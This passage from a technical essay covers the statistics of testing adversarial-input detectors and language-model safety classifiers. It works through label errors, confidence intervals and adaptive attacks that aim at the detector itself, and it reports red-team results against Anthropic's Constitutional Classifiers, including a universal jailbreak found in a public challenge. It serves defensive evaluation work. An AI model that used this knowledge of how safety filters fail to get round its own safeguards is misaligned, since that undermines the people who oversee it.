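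The formula also assumes that the detector flags harmless inputs mislabelled as attacks as rarely as it flags other clean inputs. It may well flag them more often, since something about them led a person or program to call them attacks. A high detection rate can show that the assumption is wrong. If 5% of the "attacks" are harmless and a detector flags 99% of all "attacks", it must be flagging at least 80% of the harmless ones. It may have learned to do so from training data with the same labelling errors.

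### Errors in judging whether a jailbreak worked

When a test counts only successful jailbreaks, another language model usually supplies the labels, and it makes mistakes. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared their automated evaluator with human judgments. It passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. This was the best balance between the two error rates among the evaluators they tried, and they had deliberately favoured a low miss rate.

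Suppose 100 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed, and an evaluator labels 84 of those 100 as successful, along with 341 of the 900 failures. If the test set contains only the attempts labelled successful, 80% of them are actually failures. A detector that catches 99% of successful attempts and 90% of failed ones would have a detection rate of 91.8% on this test set.

The benchmark's own results show that error rates measured on one set of responses can be badly wrong for another. Its evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to plain harmful requests and 18.65% under attack. If it had flagged 37.9% of the safe responses there, as it did in the human-labelled sample, both figures would have been at least 37.9%. Correcting the 18.65% with the error rates from that sample would give an impossible true rate of −42%. The evaluator must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses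 in the benchmark. The human-labelled sample had 859 responses, but they came from only 15 requests. Even if the correlation within requests were only ρ = 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 130 independent responses. Nine people labelled 40 of the responses, and a single person labelled each of the rest.

Other evaluators do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. One set has 330 responses that are not outright refusals, 73 of them successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages correspond to these counts:

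| Evaluator | Accuracy | Successes found, of 73 | Failures counted as successes | Share of counted successes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 13% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 35% |

JailbreakBench's total of 85 successful jailbreaks is fairly close to the true 73 because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. Its estimate of how often jailbreaks succeed is therefore tolerable, but a detector tested on those 85 responses would be tested on 30 attacks that failed and not on 18 that worked.

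Some disagreements about labels come from different definitions of harm. *Beyond AUROC* manually audited 40 responses labelled harmful by HarmBench and found that only 3 (7.5%, Wilson interval 2.6% to 19.9%) met a stricter standard of giving actionable help. Yet HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of responses in Mu's larger set, which counted even partial success as a successful jailbreak. A detection rate for "successful jailbreaks" depends on how harmful a response must be to count, so a paper should state that standard next to the rate.

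### Label errors in standard test sets

Researchers know which pictures are adversarial because they made them. But the labels for what the pictures show can still be wrong, and these labels determine the classifier's measured accuracy and which attacks count as successful. If a picture of a truck is labelled "frog", a classifier that answers "truck" is marked wrong, and an attack that changes the answer to "frog" seems to correct the error.

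Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for label errors. They compared each label with a trained model's predicted probabilities and showed each suspicious case to five people. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and it could be higher because nobody checked the labels that this comparison did not flag.

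| Test set | Confirmed label errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 of 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 of 10,000 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 2,916 of 50,000 | 5.83% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier with 99.5% accuracy makes 50 errors according to the official test labels, but 54 of those labels are known to be wrong. At that level, a small gain in accuracy may only mean that a classifier reproduces more of the labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in larger networks, which matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels didn't change the overall rankings on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6 percentage points.

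Automated searches like this one work only when errors are rare. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, found so many systematic errors that a model trained on the labels reproduced the errors with high confidence. Only human review could establish the error rate there. Human review also led to corrected labels in *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents under prompt injection. Fewer than one in ten "attacked" labels in the first draft were correct. After the developers rewrote the labelling rules, an audit of 1,200 records found 99.6% correct.

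Developers often build new benchmarks from old ones, which also spreads errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some of the wrong labels in seven benchmarks to earlier data sets that the developers had copied unchanged. Two benchmarks built from the same data set can therefore give a detector similar scores because they contain the same errors.

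When accuracy is near 100%, checking the apparent misses takes little work because there are so few. In the example with 5% label error, a detector tested on 1,000 "attacks" has 59 apparent misses. Reviewers would find that about 50 of these are harmless inputs, and removing those brings the detection rate to about 99%. But removing misses can only raise the rate, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the catches, without knowing what the detector decided. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a one-sided review. Its developers reviewed cases in which their own safety classifier flagged content that a benchmark had labelled acceptable, and changed a label only if three people agreed with the classifier. They report flip rates of 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. The original labels may well have been wrong, but every correction of this kind turns one of the classifier's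 false alarms into a catch.

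## What a test on known attacks says about new ones

Even when every label is right and the examples are unrelated, a 95% interval covers only further attacks made with the same method and settings, from the same source of pictures or prompts, and against the same protected classifier. Feature Squeezing caught 26 out of 26 FGSM pictures, which gives a Wilson interval of 87.1% to 100%. That interval applies to more FGSM pictures made from MNIST digits against that classifier, but not to pictures made by another method or by an attacker who has read the paper.

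*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is the score on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is the score over a wider population of similar questions. A detector that makes no random choices would score 26 out of 26 again on the same 26 pictures, so its benchmark score needs no interval. The Wilson interval estimates the generalized score, which covers only pictures similar to those tested.

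An operator who asks how a detector will do on "new attacks" may therefore mean one of three things. If the new attacks are of the tested kind, the interval around the measured detection rate answers the question. If they come from a family that played no part in building the detector, results on several families give a rough indication. If the attacker knows the detector, the evidence has to come from adaptive attacks or from a theorem that covers all attacks.

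### Attack families left out of training

Yun and colleagues list results for older detectors under two conditions, with the tested attack included in the detector's training and with it left out. One of these detectors, LNG, compares each picture with stored examples. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was:

| Attack | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Square | 0.988 | 0.947 |
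| PGD | 0.914 | 0.631 |
| AutoAttack | 0.840 | 0.585 |

A test on FGSM alone would have suggested that LNG detects unfamiliar attacks well. But when PGD and AutoAttack were left out of its training, it detected them only slightly better than chance. LID, another older detector, was just as uneven on ImageNet. Leaving the tested attack out of training lowered its AUROC from 0.992 to 0.903 on FGSM and from 0.981 to 0.526 on PGD.

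Yun and colleagues' detector trains only on clean images, so it can't learn the features of particular attacks. Its AUROC still varied across attacks, from 0.960 on Square to 0.9999 on AutoAttack.

Two tests can also differ when the attack has the same name. An AUROC of 0.9999 guarantees a detection rate above 99% at a 5% false alarm rate, but the same team measured 88.86% for AutoAttack at that false alarm rate in its system test. The two results can't come from the same set of scores, so something else about the tests must have differed.

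The number of attack families in a test limits what we can infer from it about the next family. Suppose new families are similar enough to the tested ones that any order of arrival is equally likely. After k families, the chance that the next has a lower detection rate than all of them is then at most 1/(k + 1), by the same counting of ranks that sets the alarm threshold. That is 20% after four families and 7.7% after the twelve in *Beyond AUROC*. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 families, however many prompts each contains. These figures are probably optimistic, because researchers tend to publish new attacks when those attacks beat existing defences.

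### An attacker who knows the detector

The gap is much larger when the attacker takes the detector into account. These are results for one system, the CIFAR-10 classifier and detector of Yun and colleagues, at a 5% false alarm rate and with the same limit on how much each pixel may change:

| Attack | Aimed at the detector too? | System accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | 99.27% |
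| SimBA | No | 97.62% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | Yes | 33.70% |
| End-to-end attack, three settings | Yes | 20.72%, 22.64% and 23.39% |

If the PGD result comes from all 10,000 test pictures, its Wilson interval is 99.1% to 99.4%. The end-to-end attack lowered system accuracy by 76 to 79 percentage points, more than 200 times the width of that interval. Doubling the number of PGD pictures would make the interval about a tenth of a point narrower but would give no information about the drop.

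The 99.27% is a share of all attacked pictures, while the results for the end-to-end attack cover only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The classifier's clean accuracy was 92.49%, so those results leave out 7.51% of pictures. If the system had handled none of those, the lowest result would be 19.2% of all pictures, and if it had handled all of them, the highest would be 29.1%. The different denominators therefore can't explain the drop, although a ten-point range would matter in a closer comparison.

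The end-to-end results are averages over five runs, and at the most damaging setting the standard deviation between runs was 8 points, compared with about 0.4 points expected from sampling error on 10,000 pictures. An attacker can keep the best run, or try all three settings on every picture, and would then do at least as well as the best single attempt. So 20.72% is closer to an upper limit on the system's accuracy against informed attackers than to an estimate of it. Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

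Accepting more false alarms raised system accuracy under the end-to-end attack, but only to between 68.5% and 74.8% at a false alarm rate of 50%. At that rate, the operator would reject half of all clean pictures, and at least a quarter of the attacks would still succeed undetected.

Replacing the classifier with one trained on adversarial pictures helped far more. System accuracy under the end-to-end attack was then 93.3% to 93.6% at the 5% setting, with a standard deviation between runs below 0.2 points. This again counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and adversarial training often lowers that share. If clean accuracy were 82.67%, like that of the adversarially trained classifier Pang and colleagues tested, 93.5% would mean between 77% and 95% of all attacked pictures, depending on the results for the excluded ones.

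Attackers can also design inputs that set off the alarm while the classifier stays correct. *RedHerring Attack* reports that such inputs lowered the average share of texts that detectors let through by 20 to 71 percentage points. A clean detection rate measured on ordinary inputs therefore gives no upper limit on the false alarms an attacker can cause.

### A theorem that covers every small alteration

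No one can test every adaptive attack, but Tramèr's theorem, used earlier to compare detectors with classifiers, covers all alterations up to a given size. Suppose a system of classifier and detector rejects or mislabels a share α of clean inputs, and its robust risk with detection is β for alterations up to size ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects an input and mislabels at most a share α of clean inputs. For at most a share β of inputs, some alteration of size up to ε/2 makes this classifier give a wrong label.

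The new classifier keeps the system's label if there is one, and otherwise uses the search described earlier. The factor of two comes from the triangle inequality. An accepted input within ε/2 of the altered picture is at most ε from the original, and a system that handles the original gives the right label to everything it accepts within that distance. If the search finds nothing, the classifier outputs a random label. This happens only when the system rejects the clean picture, and such pictures already count towards β.

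Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, a classifier that is robust to attacks of size ε/2 becomes a detector for attacks of size ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. But this detector rejects many clean inputs, and its clean accuracy is only guaranteed to match the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

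### Checking a published claim

The theorem turns a claim about detection, which is hard to judge, into a claim about classification, which researchers can compare with a long record of results. Tramèr's example of 75% accuracy against 30%, mentioned earlier, comes from a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues (2019). Its results amounted to 75% robust accuracy with detection (1 minus the robust risk with detection) for alterations of length 2.9. The implied classifier would be 75% accurate under any attack of half that length, 1.45.

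The same table includes two detectors already discussed here and one by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), which had been tested on adaptive attacks:

| Detector | Pictures | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the alteration size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
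| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

The first three claims imply a classifier better than any known at the time. The fourth doesn't, but that isn't evidence that it is true, because any claim that is modest enough passes this check, and a stronger attack could still refute it.

The row for Raghuram and colleagues shows that an adaptive test can be weak. On handwritten digits, they reported good detection for alterations of length up to 8.9. Tramèr points out that this is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often submit an ordinary picture of another digit, which no detector can recognise as an attack.

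Certified defences test the factor of two more cleanly, because their accuracy is mathematically guaranteed and doesn't depend on how hard anyone attacked them. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier handled 39% of pictures when each pixel could change by 4/255, and a certified detector handled 37% at 8/255. When both sizes were doubled, the classifier handled 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. In these two cases, the option to reject inputs let the detector withstand changes almost exactly twice as large, which is the doubling the theorem allows.

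### Where the theorem stops

The theorem is about the worst alteration within the limit. Many of the surveyed papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as approximations of the worst case. The theorem cannot contradict a paper that claims only that its detector catches 98% of FGSM pictures. The check is for readers who take such a figure to mean that the detector stops every attack of that size.

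The construction also ignores how much computation the search needs, so a sceptic could reply that very accurate but impossibly slow classifiers may be easy to build. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows, but gives a reason to doubt it. Adversarially trained classifiers can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on their CIFAR-10 training pictures and do badly only on new ones, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power. The construction uses no extra data. I think this is a good reason for suspicion, but not a refutation.

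The theorem also depends on how distance is measured. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as a sticker placed on an object, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A jailbreak written from scratch is even further from what the theorem covers, because it isn't a small change to any clean prompt.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) looked for a way around this result in *Two Heads are Better than One* by letting the defender also learn from the unlabelled test inputs, including the attacked ones. Using Tramèr's idea of rejecting inputs near a border between labels, they proved that such a defender can tolerate alterations three times as large as it could without rejection, on data with the same gap between classes. The guarantee applies only if the procedure finds a suitable classifier, which it may not.

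On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, their practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier that couldn't reject. That comparison favours rejection, because an alarm on an attacked picture counts as a success. A fairer comparison is with the best classifier against changes half as large, which Tramèr puts at about 79%. By the converse, such a classifier can be turned into a slow detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The practical version's 73.9% is lower, so it doesn't contradict the factor of two, but it is fast enough to run.

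Language models raise a different problem, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that detecting an attack and mitigating it, which means answering correctly despite the attack, are equivalent for classification. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, they also constructed a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is not.

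A later version of that work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), lets the attacker submit any input and limits both sides' computing power. It states that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in this setting. Its proof for classification relies on a defence that can raise an alarm when two models disagree about a label, since at most one of them can be right. Two different answers to an open-ended prompt may both be right, so disagreement between them isn't a sign of error. The proofs use artificial generative tasks and leave open how well detection can work for an actual chatbot.

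### What tests on known attacks are good for

A fixed set of attacks is repeatable, so a developer can run two versions of a detector on the same files and count the attacks on which they disagree. Improvising an attack on each version wouldn't allow that comparison. Adaptive methods are also repeatable once published. Yun and colleagues, for example, used Orthogonal-PGD, a method from 2021, to compare six detectors at a 5% false alarm rate. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, their own system kept 33.70% accuracy, a rival called BEYOND kept 13.80%, and the other four kept 0%. With changes of up to 0.01, about a third as large, BEYOND kept 88.38% and their system 75.40%. Such a ranking applies to the attack and size tested, and can reverse at a different size.

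Failure on a known attack is more informative than success, because a system's accuracy against the worst possible attack can't be higher than its accuracy against any particular one. Tests with AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, had already shown that Yun and colleagues' system could guarantee no more than 88.86% accuracy at the 5% setting. DkNN, an older detector, had an AUROC of 0.512 on PGD, which is enough to show that it offers little protection without designing an adaptive attack.

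Known attacks also matter because some real attackers will presumably copy published methods. How far the good result carries over depends on how many attackers use other methods. Suppose 99% of attacks on Yun and colleagues' system were ordinary PGD and 1% were the informed end-to-end attack at its most damaging setting. Ignoring the difference in denominators, system accuracy under attack would fall only from 99.27% to 98.48%. But the undetected success rate would more than double, from 0.73% to 1.52%, and the end-to-end attacks would account for more than half of it.

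## Reading the three figures together with their uncertainty

In an invented example, a test of an image classifier and its detector gives an accuracy of 99.4%, a clean detection rate of 99.0% and an adversarial detection rate of 95.0%. The classifier labelled 1,988 of 2,000 clean pictures correctly, and the detector flagged 20 of the 2,000. The testers then used one method to attack 1,000 other pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack fooled the classifier on 40 of them, and the detector flagged 38 of those. The testers had fixed the detector's threshold beforehand, using 5,000 separate clean pictures.

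Wilson's formula gives these intervals:

| Figure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, classifier alone | 1,988 of 2,000 | 99.4% | 99.0–99.7% |
| False alarm rate | 20 of 2,000 | 1.0% | 0.65–1.54% |
| Attack success rate, classifier alone | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% | 3.0–5.4% |
| Detection rate on successful attacks | 38 of 40 | 95.0% | 83.5–98.6% |
| Undetected success rate | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.055–0.73% |

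A reader can conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks of this kind get past the whole system, but cannot conclude that the detector catches 90% of the successful ones. The classifier stopped 960 of the 1,000 attacks on its own, so few attacks would succeed undetected even with a mediocre detector. A detector that caught only 84% of successful attacks would let through 4% × 16%, or 0.64% of all attempts, which is still within the last interval.

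The uncertainty in the undetected success rate is small in percentage points but large relative to the rate itself. The upper limit is 13 times the lower limit because the estimate depends on the same two misses as the detection rate. An operator who expects 100,000 such attacks should plan for about 55 to 730 undetected successes.

The testers didn't count alarms on the 960 failed attacks. Over all attempts, the detection rate could therefore be anything from 3.8% to 99.8%.

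On clean pictures, the detector's 20 false alarms outnumber the classifier's 12 errors. System clean accuracy is between 98.4% and 99.0%, depending on how many of the 12 misclassified pictures the detector also flagged. The detector therefore lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, from 96.0% to 99.8%. If all errors count equally, it raises overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 10% to 21% of inputs.

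### Changing one input at a time

A buyer might want evidence for three claims: the detector catches at least 90% of successful attacks, fewer than 1% of attacks get past the system, and the false alarm rate is below 1%. The test supports a claim if the whole 95% interval satisfies it.

| Test | Successful attacks caught | Undetected success rate | False alarm rate | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
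| Original | 38 of 40 (83.5–98.6%) | 0.2% (0.055–0.73%) | 1.0% (0.65–1.54%) | Under 1% get through |
| Ten times as many attacks | 380 of 400 (92.4–96.7%) | 0.2% (0.13–0.31%) | unchanged | At least 90% caught; under 1% get through |
| Weaker classifier | 380 of 400 (92.4–96.7%) | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) | unchanged | At least 90% caught |
| One more miss | 37 of 40 (80.1–97.4%) | 0.3% (0.10–0.88%) | unchanged | Under 1% get through |
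| Stricter threshold | 32 of 40 (65.2–89.5%) | 0.8% (0.41–1.57%) | 0.25% (0.11–0.58%) | False alarms under 1% |

With 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, no rate changes, but the claim about the detector now has enough evidence.

The weaker classifier lets 400 of the original 1,000 attacks succeed. Its detector has the same 95% detection rate and a narrower interval, so it looks better on paper, while ten times as many attacks get past the system. (A different classifier would also leave different successful attacks, so the rate might not stay at 95%.)

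One more miss would raise the estimated undetected success rate by half but wouldn't change which claims the test supports. A second extra miss would raise the upper limit to 1.02%, and the test would then support none of the three claims.

With the stricter threshold, testers can make the claim about false alarms but not the one about attacks. They have to choose the threshold before they see these results.

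### Stating both detection rates at once

If each detection rate has a 95% interval and the two samples are independent, both intervals contain the true rates in only about 90% of tests (0.95 × 0.95). *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons* (Westphal and Zapf, 2024) describes the simplest remedy for medical tests, which is to divide the permitted 5% error between the two rates. Each interval then has 97.5% confidence, so 2.24 replaces 1.96 in Wilson's formula. In the invented test, this gives 98.4–99.4% for the clean detection rate and 81.1–98.8% for the adversarial one. On a graph with one rate on each axis, the two intervals form a rectangle that contains the true pair in about 95% of tests.

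Dividing the error between the two rates is unnecessary if the question is only whether both exceed minimums fixed in advance. A detector whose true rate is below one minimum can pass only if the test for that minimum is wrong, and that test already has an error rate of 5%. Suppose the minimums are 98% for clean inputs and 85% for successful attacks. The one-sided 95% Wilson lower limits are 98.6% and 86.0%, so the detector passes. If the error were divided, the second limit would be 83.5% and the detector would fail.

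Choosing among several detectors or thresholds on the same data requires an adjustment. Westphal and Zapf simulated ten candidate tests under the least favourable conditions. Testing without an adjustment wrongly approved at least one candidate in 20% or more of the simulations, against a target of 2.5%. In more realistic simulations, the rate of wrong approvals was almost always below 0.5% with every method. They recommend a bootstrap that keeps each patient's results on all the candidates together when resampling.

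For the invented test, Youden's J is 0.950 − 0.010 = 0.940. With a fixed threshold, its variance is the sum of the variances of the two rates:

0.95 × 0.05 / 40 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000 = 0.0011875 + 0.0000050

The 40 successful attacks contribute 99.6% of the variance. The textbook interval would run from 0.872 to 1.008, above the maximum of 1. Newcombe's method avoids this by combining the Wilson limits, and gives 0.825 to 0.976. Even with unlimited clean pictures, the lower limit would remain 0.825. Doubling the successful attacks to 80, with 76 caught, would narrow the interval to 0.868 to 0.971.

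### Dividing a testing budget

The invented test used 3,000 pictures, but it had far more clean ones than J needed. Dong, Tang and Rosenberger (2012), in *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials*, derive the best split for studies that compare medical tests. Their derivation applies to any estimate whose variance has the form v₁/m + v₂/n, where m and n are the sizes of the two groups. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when:

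m / n = √(v₁ / v₂)

For J, v₁ is 0.95 × 0.05 and v₂ is 0.01 × 0.99, so the best ratio is 2.2 successful attacks for each clean picture. The invented test had one successful attack for every 50 clean pictures.

At a success rate of 4%, however, each successful attack takes 25 attempts on average. If an attempt takes as much compute as running a clean picture, the same minimisation divides the ratio of successful attacks to clean pictures by √25, to 0.44.

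The best split also depends on the goal. J treats a point of false alarms and a point of misses alike, although ratios of errors matter more near 100%. Minimising the sum of the two *relative* variances, each variance divided by the square of its error rate, keeps more clean pictures:

| Use of 3,000 runs | Clean pictures | Attack attempts | Expected successful attacks | Expected false alarms | Expected misses |
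|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 2,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Best for J | 251 | 2,749 | 110 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Best for error ratios | 940 | 2,060 | 82 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

Both alternatives at least double the number of attempts. With the split that is best for J, the false alarm rate would depend on two or three alarms, which few operators could accept when most of their inputs are clean.

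Clean pictures are worth more if they also determine the threshold. Janes and Pepe (2006) studied this split for a single medical marker in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*. Dong and colleagues quote their formula for detection at a fixed false alarm rate, which divides the first ratio by the slope of the detection rate against the false alarm rate. With a slope of 4, the best ratio falls from 2.2 successful attacks per clean picture to 0.55, before allowing for cost.

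These calculations depend on the rates that the test is meant to measure. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with assumed values, re-estimating the variances partway through and dividing the remaining budget accordingly. In their cancer example, the best ratio estimated from 60 patients with the disease and 60 without was 1.53. With 353 people in total, using that ratio instead of the original 0.62 raised the chance of detecting a real difference from 43.8% to 50.9%.

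This procedure can go badly wrong when the detection rate is near 100%. If the detector catches all of the first 20 attacks, the estimated variance is zero and the formula assigns no further attacks. A tester should plan with a cautious detection rate, such as the lower Wilson limit, instead of the observed rate.

### A published safety classifier

Anthropic guards its Claude language models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Language models write training examples for the filters from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that specifies which content to permit or block. In the first generation, one filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

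*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions of a safeguard. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic. The improved version covered only chemical weapons and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Its jailbreak result comes from automated attempts. The abstract reports the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points a few lines apart, so a hurried reader could think both figures describe the same version.

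For the improved version, the automated test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the filters' training. The success rate was 86% without the filters and under 5% with them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary, gives the rate with filters as 4.4% but mentions 10,000 attempts. The Wilson interval for 4.4% is 3.9–5.0% with 5,681 attempts and 4.0–4.8% with 10,000, so the difference in the number of attempts hardly affects the uncertainty.

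The paper's "95% blocked" figure is for the whole system, including Claude, which refused 14% of the attempts without the filters. If the filters never turned a failed attempt into a successful one, they stopped (86 − 4.4)/86, or 94.9%, of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. This rate has an interval of 94.2–95.5% and is based on about 4,900 successful attacks, whereas the invented detector's 95.0% was based on 40.

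These intervals assume independent attempts, but all the attempts used the same ten questions. In the prototype test, the number of successful reports per question ranged from 4 to more than 30, so the questions clearly differ in difficulty. Even a correlation of 0.05 within questions would make the 5,681 attempts only as informative as about 190 independent ones and widen the interval for the 4.4% figure to roughly 2.3–8.3%. Sharma and colleagues' error bars use the textbook formula, which is adequate for counts this large but ignores the grouping of attempts by question.

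The 0.38-point increase is 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant, which would be true for two separate samples of 5,000 if refusal rates were above about 1%. If both systems processed the same conversations and the filters could only add refusals, the filters caused all 19, and the increase has an interval of 0.24–0.59 points. Random variation in Claude's own refusals would weaken that conclusion. Either way, the lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the filters add no refusals.

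In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the chemical-weapons filters for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. No one could have predicted this from the 4.4% figure, because that figure came from a fixed set of attempts and these attackers could adapt.

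### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that uses less compute. A simple classifier monitors Claude's internal signals in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, which checks the prompt and answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three flags on average.

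Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38 percentage point *increase* in refusals, which was measured on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate is about 32%.

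For attacks, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They published rates without intervals. These exact intervals treat every query as an independent trial:

| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
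| Single filter for prompt and answer | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but this is weak evidence because the rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the system were just as vulnerable as the older design, it would still account for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. It also refuses more traffic than the two intermediate systems. The strongest argument for it is that it needs only about one fortieth of the single filter's computation.

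Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because an attacker may send thousands of related queries while developing one jailbreak. The guarded models also differed, and the rewards and questions changed partway through. The count of five for the third system leaves out universal jailbreaks that experts outside the reward programme found with considerable effort and automated tools.

The published counts don't give an adversarial detection rate for the final system. They show how often people found a serious jailbreak, but not how many successful attacks the filters caught.

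### What to put in a test report

With the following details, readers can repeat the calculations in this section. The last column uses the improved first-generation filters as an example.

| Detail | Invented test | Sharma and colleagues, improved filters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 20 false alarms on 2,000 clean pictures; 1,000 attacks, 40 successful, 38 of those flagged | 5,000 conversations and 5,681 attempts; results as percentages |
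| Denominator rule | Detection: successful attacks on correctly labelled pictures. Undetected success: all attempts on such pictures | All attempts that had worked on a model without refusal training |
| Threshold source | 5,000 separate clean pictures, fixed before the test | Highest detection on a jailbreak set, within false-alarm limits on two prompt collections |
| Attack families | One method, not adapted to the detector | Combinations of published and new techniques, some aimed at filters; ten questions |
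| Intervals | Wilson; 97.5% each for a joint statement | Textbook 95%, no allowance for shared questions |
| Clean inputs, without → with detector | 99.4% → 98.4–99.0% correct | Refusals up 0.38 points |
| Attacked inputs, without → with detector | 96.0% → 99.8% handled | 14% → 95.6% blocked |
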